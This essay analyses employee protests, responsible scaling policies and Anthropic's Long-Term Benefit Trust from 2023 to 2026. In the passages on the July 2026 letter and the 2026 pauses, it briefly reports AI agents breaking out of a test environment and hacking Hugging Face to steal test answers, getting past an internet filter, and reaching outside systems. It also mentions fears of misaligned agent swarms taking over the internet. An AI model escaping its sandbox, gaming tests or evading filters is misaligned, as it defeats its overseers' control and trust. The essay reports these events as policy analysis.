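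OpenAI could easily drop the exit clause, and defending it was embarrassing, especially for a company trying to recruit. Giving chips to the Superalignment team, however, would have left fewer for the next product. The team's researchers could threaten to resign, but that put little pressure on managers who thought the team's work could wait. By contrast, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they got what they wanted within days.

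### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the main AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress.

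The signatories wanted to be able to have a pause later, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause." A government could help by checking that every company was really slowing down and holding them all to the same rules. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back may also break antitrust law, a problem one OpenAI signatory raised.

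The letter had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,224 the next day and later 1,324, the figure given by the programmer Simon Willison, who noticed Sutskever's name on the list. Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Joe Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also signed.

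The numbers are less impressive as a share of staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening that compared signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who had not signed were not necessarily against the letter, since many may not have heard about it yet. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

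Signing was barely dissent for Anthropic's staff. In June the company had argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, and the signatories said nearly the same in July. Staff elsewhere took more of a risk. Swante Scholz, a Google engineer, commented that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories hid their names, a high share for such a mild request, though some may have feared online abuse or a future employer more than their current boss.

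Nate Soares, who works at Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, thought the 2026 letter was far too mild. The signatories began by saying that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Thezvi agreed that the letter was soft, but thought a much stronger one would not have attracted so many prominent people. By contrast, the thirteen signatories of 2024 had asked their employers for something difficult, and most of their colleagues had not joined them.

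A mild letter can still help people coordinate. A researcher at OpenAI may privately want a slowdown but assume that researchers at Google don't. A public list of signatories shows each of them that the others agree, and that everyone knows it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the startup Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as his reason for signing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Whether OpenAI slows down or speeds up, Anthropic can have more customers by speeding up than by slowing down. Common knowledge would be enough if each company were happy to slow down as long as the others did, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies also need a way to catch and punish cheats. That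 is why the signatories asked for tools as well as declaring their good intentions.

### What came after, and what came because of it

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within a day. These endorsements are the only result that clearly came from the letter, and they required little of either company. OpenAI committed itself only to the view that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

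The events that followed the letter may have had a different cause. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reported that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies before the letter appeared. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), written on 3 September by the legislators behind the main state laws on frontier AI, said that recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies had thrown the need for protection into "sharp relief". The hack also led to OpenAI's training pauses that summer.

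The strongest candidate for a delayed effect is an essay that Amodei published on 12 September. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules and report incidents.
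2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" there in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

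Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase and linked to it, but said two other things had changed his mind: AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He also added embedded evaluators; the signatories had asked the government for help but had not asked to let anyone into their offices. Given Anthropic's position in June, he could easily have written the same essay without the letter.

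The case for some influence is stronger at OpenAI. About 350 of its employees, including its chief scientist, had publicly said that the world might need to slow down. That made it easier for Altman to agree with a competitor and more awkward for him to refuse. But the hack, which was OpenAI's own failure, had given him the same reasons to agree. Outsiders can't tell how much the employees' statement and the hack each contributed to the discussions he described.

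Amodei also had commercial reasons to like the idea of a coordinated slowdown, since a company in the lead loses less from one than the companies trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to list its shares. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

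### How far the companies let the evaluators in

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody doing this job should have other significant business with the company being evaluated. They were right, because a firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to go easy on it.

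Anthropic's later agreement with the nonprofit METR was much better. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model design details, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, which gives worried employees the kind of independent listener that signers of the 2024 letter had asked for.

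OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He makes a similar complaint about both companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he attributes the problem to the cost and trouble of protecting trade secrets.

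### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned in early September, just before Amodei's essay appeared. NDTV reported that month that he had warned AI could kill all humans and had left before his shares vested. His warning was more credible because he gave up money by leaving.

Coxon's post about his resignation spread so widely on social media that some people suspected an organised campaign. Alberto mentions the suspicion but considers it irrelevant, because the resignation made AI safety a mainstream concern either way. Alberto is mostly right. A planned announcement can still be sincere, and the 2024 letter obviously took planning too. It would matter if someone had paid Coxon, or if he had exaggerated his beliefs to get attention.

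Coxon's warning came two months before Anthropic's stock market listing and, like the company's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release, may have helped to advertise its technology. But almost any warning from inside an AI company could do that, so this is weak evidence about his motives.

Amodei did not name the resignation as a reason for his essay. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says only that the essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced concerns.

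### Leaving alone or objecting together

| Protest | Cost to those involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against Project Maven, 2018 | Low for most signatories | Google did not renew the contract, but others continued the project |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, 2024 | He risked about $1.7 million | OpenAI dropped the clause on vested shares |
| Leike's resignation, 2024 | His job, though he had another within weeks | OpenAI broke up his team |
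| "Right to Warn", 2024 | A risk to careers; six signed anonymously | OpenAI set up new ways to report concerns but gave no right to go public |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Low, since several bosses signed too | Companies endorsed it; later effects are uncertain |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | His unvested shares | Wide publicity, but no known change at Anthropic |

The number of people protesting matters less than one might expect. The refusal of one man, Kokotajlo, did more to change a company's behaviour than a letter with 1,324 signatures has so far. He was asking OpenAI to stop doing something it could not defend, and documents and journalists supported his case. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, though, and protests that worked are more likely to become famous.

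Belfield also treated employees as "veto players", people whose agreement is needed before anything can change. Google's managers and the Pentagon both wanted more military AI, but they needed engineers to build it, so the engineers could block it by refusing. A slowdown is harder to achieve because the companies are already racing, and slowing them would require agreement from several companies and at least two governments, any one of which could block it. Employees are therefore better placed to stop a new project than to slow down an entire industry.

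Job candidates can also put pressure on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Recruits give up nothing by doing this, and it could plausibly influence a company that is short of talent. But Amodei gives no examples that outsiders could check, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

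### What the law protects

Traditional whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. An AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law, so these laws may not cover the most important warnings. Anthropic's listing brings its staff under American rules that protect employees of public companies who report fraud against investors. These rules would probably protect an employee who reported that the company had lied to shareholders about a safety test, but they would not protect one who reported that it was building a dangerous model if it had told shareholders the truth.

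California filled part of the gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report activities by the company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers or certain colleagues. Large AI companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell those who use it how their reports are being handled. The law does not protect an ordinary engineer who discovers the same danger, or anyone who goes to a newspaper.

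European law goes further on that last point. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth principle in the 2024 letter, but it applies only to breaches of the law. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress did not pass it that year.

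A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows why it matters whom employees take their concerns to. Within weeks of Altman's promise to let evaluators in, the company fired three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had been fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if Balesni and Korbak are, California's law may not have helped them, because it doesn't protect reports to an evaluator like METR, which is a private nonprofit.

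### Will the power last?

Belfield expected researchers to lose some bargaining power as universities trained more of them, unless demand grew just as fast. He did not consider what would happen if AI did the research. Alex Cloud, an Anthropic researcher who signed the 2026 letter, wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now "I don't write code". He tells Claude what to test, and Claude runs the experiments.

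Whether this weakens Cloud's position depends on what the remaining people do. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers threaten to quit, the company stands to lose about 30% of its research when people do all the work. If AI systems do 80% of the research without supervision and people do the other 20%, it stands to lose only 6%.

But if AI systems do 80% of the work and a researcher has to check every result before the company can use it, losing 300 of those researchers could still slow everything down by 30%. For a while, researchers might even become harder to replace, because each would be directing far more work than before. Their power would fall sharply once the company trusted AI systems to check each other, which is also when many signatories think AI development would become most dangerous.

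Employees would still know things that outsiders don't, and a former employee's warning can embarrass a company even if it no longer needs her work. But a company that needs fewer people can also let fewer people see what it is doing. If only a handful of executives with large shareholdings can see it, there may be nobody left to write a letter, and the public would depend on whatever access METR and other evaluators had secured by then.

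## From outside proposal to company rule: scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

A company with a scaling policy writes down, before it has built a dangerous model, what it would have to do about one. This moves the argument earlier, since employees who object to a launch often do so after managers have set a date and promised the product to customers. A small nonprofit developed the idea in 2023, and by March 2026 twelve AI companies had adopted such a policy. Anthropic, the first to do so, had by then dropped the most demanding part of its policy, a promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

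### If a model can do X

A scaling policy consists mainly of rules of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first." METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a bioweapon already, so X is the ability to supply that expertise to people who lack it. Before anyone uses such a model, including the company's own staff, the company must make sure nobody can get it to help with a weapon. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could get around the other protections. If the company can't prevent theft, it must stop developing models with that ability until its security improves.

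Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar rule. It applies once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers (AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls.

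Scaling policies depend on noticing dangers in time. METR admitted in 2023 that the science of testing models was very new, and that nobody could be sure of designing tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms.

### Who carried the idea into the companies

METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. The center relied on donations, including a 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals credited Christiano with many of the ideas in scaling policies, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky, who was still at Open Philanthropy, also helped pitch the idea. He and Christiano were former housemates of Dario Amodei.

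Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general explanation. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for creating the framework that inspired its own. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials, and said the system "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, of which Christiano was then a trustee.

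Anthropic would probably have written some kind of safety policy anyway, but it says the design came from outside the company, which is much better evidence of influence than shared housing.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, developed by a team led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who had joined the company. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Allan Dafoe, one of three employees who introduced it, had founded GovAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

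Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar ones "within a few months," although DeepMind took eight months. The British government had also been pressing AI companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example was probably one cause among several. The idea of responsible scaling may also have reached the companies through the government, since a British minister was already talking about it that September.

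In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, to sign commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a policy with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Nobody had the power to punish a company that broke these promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar policies in early 2026, so on their count at least four of the sixteen had none.

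### What the policy changed at Anthropic

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer make a strong case that the model was unable to help someone build a weapon. It had not established that the model had this ability.

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the policy's later revision, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and with partners who sold Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public standard gave them a reason to cooperate.

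His account is specific enough to be believable, though he was judging his own work. One commenter thought anyone could still get past the protections on any company's model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious weapons builder. He admitted he had spent only about five hours thinking about it. Even if the commenter is right, Anthropic did a lot of work that it would probably have put off without a written rule.

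Anthropic also relaxed some of its rules as they came closer to applying. The month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2023 it had promised to write the safeguards for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but in February 2026 it described its higher levels as "largely undefined."

Anthropic has been open about smaller failures. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. These matter less than Anthropic narrowing the security standard just as it was about to become expensive to meet.

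### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from the next version, 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights from state-backed hackers is now only a recommendation for the industry.

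Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. Those are the situations in which a delay would least harm its competitive position.

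Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to explain this in the report and get approval from both the board and the Trust.

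Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to the world depends on every company, so if one paused and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of nearly 6%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to about 4%. For the pause to make the world less safe, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 3%. That could happen, perhaps because they no longer had a careful rival to copy, but Anthropic has not shown that it is likely.

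The argument about testing is stronger. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so that it could use the results to persuade governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity," in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped with biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

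The same problem arose with AI research. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment required more subjective judgement than it liked. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of such thresholds, because some of the higher ones would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop. He thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Still, the old policy was flawed, because penalizing a company for an honest test result gives it a reason to test badly. Version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept a higher one.

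Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic announced the change on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its limits on military use. The timing made some people suspicious, but the dispute is unlikely to be the cause, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, justified the change by saying it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relayed a report in TIME.

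### Had Karnofsky learned something, or been captured?

Karnofsky helped create scaling policies while Open Philanthropy paid him, and later led the loosening of the best-known one as an Anthropic employee married to the company's president. From outside, this is consistent with either capture or learning from experience.

His defence is that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safeguards, give legislators something to copy, and build agreement about the dangers. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which it should pause anyway, but he has described them in a private document, so outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it.

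ARC Evals' 2023 proposal partly supports Karnofsky. It allowed a company to keep going if its rivals were too dangerous and it had tried everything else, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action." But the company would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and its second broadened this to cover rivals who crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause therefore always had exceptions. Karnofsky now thinks the required warning was too dramatic, because a company would probably have to give it before it could convince anyone.

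Anthropic's staff had given people a different impression. The commenter who doubted the protections wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic titled a post "RSPs are pauses done right." *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists it near a critic's reply, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong." Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the misunderstanding. But thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky did not work there when it made the commitments. He can explain what he wanted from them, but is less well placed to say what the company meant.

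The critics disagree about whether Karnofsky changed his mind. The commenter who felt misled by Anthropic called his statements "consistent across time." Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that he had once written a report recommending if-then commitments. Karnofsky says he now finds binding commitments harder to get right than he had thought. The exception in the 2023 text is the best evidence that he didn't invent his reasons after joining Anthropic.

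Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they argued that if rivals are the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. They also worried that other companies would drop their own promises without publishing anything like the new risk reports.

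The change looks worse in light of the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised governments that it would not build a model whose risks it could not control. That promise made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic has not clearly broken it, since Karnofsky said in February that the company had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, but its published policy now allows it to do so.

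### What stopped work in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026, which makes it possible to check whether their written thresholds were the reason.

| Decision | Cause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, April | The model's hacking ability, for which its policy had no threshold |
| OpenAI pauses some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, August | A written threshold, soon after an incident |
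| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer | An incident: the Hugging Face hack |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training exercises, August | Incidents: its models had got into outside systems |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An incident: an agent got past an internet filter |
| Anthropic pauses training of its next flagship for over a month | Security concerns; no known threshold |
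| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models, November | Safeguards had to catch up; no known threshold |

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best case for written thresholds. Under the company's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for hacking, and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold affected how OpenAI handled the model but did not prevent its release. The hack in July had also given OpenAI an obvious reason to tighten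 its controls, whatever its framework required.

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced new security controls, according to the newsletter *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). People wrote scaling policies to make companies act before something went wrong, but OpenAI took these steps after the hack.

In February, Anthropic removed all mention of hacking from its scaling policy, which had listed it only as an ability to keep under assessment. Weeks later, the company judged its Mythos model too good at hacking to release. In late May it said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards that would let it offer similar models to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic followed the logic of a scaling policy by withholding the model while it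 worked on safeguards, even though its own policy did not mention hacking.

The Straits Times reported that Amodei cited this case in October when he answered a critic on X who had attacked the dropped pledge. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Only about two months passed between the announcement and the general release, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date. Mythos is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue when no rule requires it to. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the pledge, because Anthropic could choose differently next time.

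Anthropic chose caution again in November. Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy saying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

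In February Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a scaling policy. The events of 2026 mostly match his prediction. The policies may still have helped indirectly, since a company that already tests for dangerous abilities and has staff responsible for safeguards can react faster when something goes wrong.

### What a voluntary rule is worth

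The main advantage of a voluntary rule is that a company can adopt it quickly. Anthropic had a policy in force in September 2023, more than two years before California's law on frontier AI took effect. Its staff could also work out technical details that legislators would have struggled to specify, such as how to run classifiers without blocking too many harmless requests.

Companies' scaling policies gave legislators something to copy. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules that require developers of the most powerful models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky observed that it is much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them does, which helps to explain why legislators copied the frameworks but not the commitment to pause. In his view, no government has come close to requiring companies to stop under certain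 conditions or to adopt specific, ambitious safeguards.

The main weakness is that the company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as one that let the Trust request an outside review of the risk reports. But the company proposes the changes and its board approves them, so outsiders can only object.

California's law partly fixes this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and explain important changes. But each company still writes its own framework. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a document separate from its scaling policy, so it could break a promise in that policy without necessarily breaking the law.

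## Formal power at Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market listing

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's scaling policy, so it matters who chooses the board. Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, has had the right to choose a growing share of the directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust could elect most of the directors, and the seven founders had just over half the votes on most other shareholder matters.

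### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware and other American states offer to businesses with a social purpose. Investors own it and can profit from it like any other company. But its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

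This status matters mostly for what it permits. Directors of an ordinary company have plenty of freedom too, but they are supposed to justify their decisions by some benefit to shareholders. Anthropic's directors can give up a profitable opportunity for the public's sake and say so. The company told investors it might delay or abandon such opportunities even if the share price suffered, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

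The status compels much less, because Delaware law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. A board could release a risky model after deciding that the medical benefits outweighed the danger. A court will normally accept that decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and didn't choose something no sensible person would approve.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth (about 20,600 shares at Anthropic's first closing price), whichever is less. Someone who owns no shares can sue if Claude injures her, but not because the directors gave humanity too little weight. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so that status alone is no reason to expect Anthropic to be more careful than OpenAI.

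### The trust's single share

Anthropic created the trust to give its directors a stronger reason to take the public benefit seriously. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special share, Class T, which Anthropic added to its charter when it closed its $450 million funding round in 2023. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some directors.

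The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages, depending on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. In late 2023 the trust chose one of five directors and was due to choose three, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. By the time of the listing, it could elect a majority.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Anthropic says, for example, that the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

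Anthropic gave shareholders a way to change the trust in case its five trustees, who choose each other and answer to nobody, made serious mistakes. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that, without them, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

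That complaint was reasonable, because a 90% threshold would make the trust very hard to overrule, while a 60% threshold might let a few large investors do it quickly. The 2026 prospectus shifted attention from investors to Anthropic's founders and employees. thezvi reads it as allowing those two groups to overrule the trust if they act together.

### Who the trustees have been

| Trustee | Served | Connection to effective altruism |
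|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, the current chair | From 2023 | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | From 2023 until at least October 2025 | Head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has funded |
| Zach Robinson | From 2023 until at least October 2025 | Worked at Open Philanthropy; later led the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Advised Open Philanthropy, which funded his research center |
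| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded |
| Richard Fontaine | From 2025 | Head of a security think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | From 2026 | Headed the Carnegie Endowment when Holden Karnofsky worked there |
| Ben Bernanke | From 2026 | None known |

All five original trustees had worked for EA organisations, advised them or led bodies that took their money. In July 2026 the trust had four members, Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke, and planned to add a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Only Shah, of the four, had worked for an EA organisation.

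The movement's presence on the trust therefore shrank as the trust gained power. It isn't clear whether the trustees wanted some distance from effective altruism or just wanted colleagues whom people in government and finance would respect. Someone who joined the trust in 2023 to represent the movement's worries about AI would have had one board seat to fill, and would probably have left before the trust could fill most of the board.

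### What the trust has done

The trust's best-known decisions are its appointments to the board. In 2024 it elected Jay Kreps, the head of a data software company. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom Jaan Tallinn had chosen for the board, stepped down at the same time. In 2025 the trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who now leads the independent directors.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in Donald Trump's first White House, as members of the board's safety and risk committee. Neither made his name in AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long critique of Anthropic on the EA Forum, says that at least one director elected by the trust had shown no visible interest in existential risk. Thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good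 governance than one for AI safety.

He seems to be right, but this isn't necessarily a weakness. OpenAI's directors knew a lot about AI risk in 2023 and still lost, partly because the staff and investors did not trust their judgement. An executive who has run a large company might do better in the same fight. But he might also be slower to see that a fight was necessary, and if he missed the danger, his skill with investors would not help the public.

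The trustees also have a say in the scaling policy, but they are not publicly known to have removed a director, blocked a model or elected anyone the founders opposed. That could mean the founders have behaved well, the trustees object in private, or the trustees have been reluctant to object.

### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any other company's, through the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of the shares were new, and the founders sold the rest, worth about $2 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus also included plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

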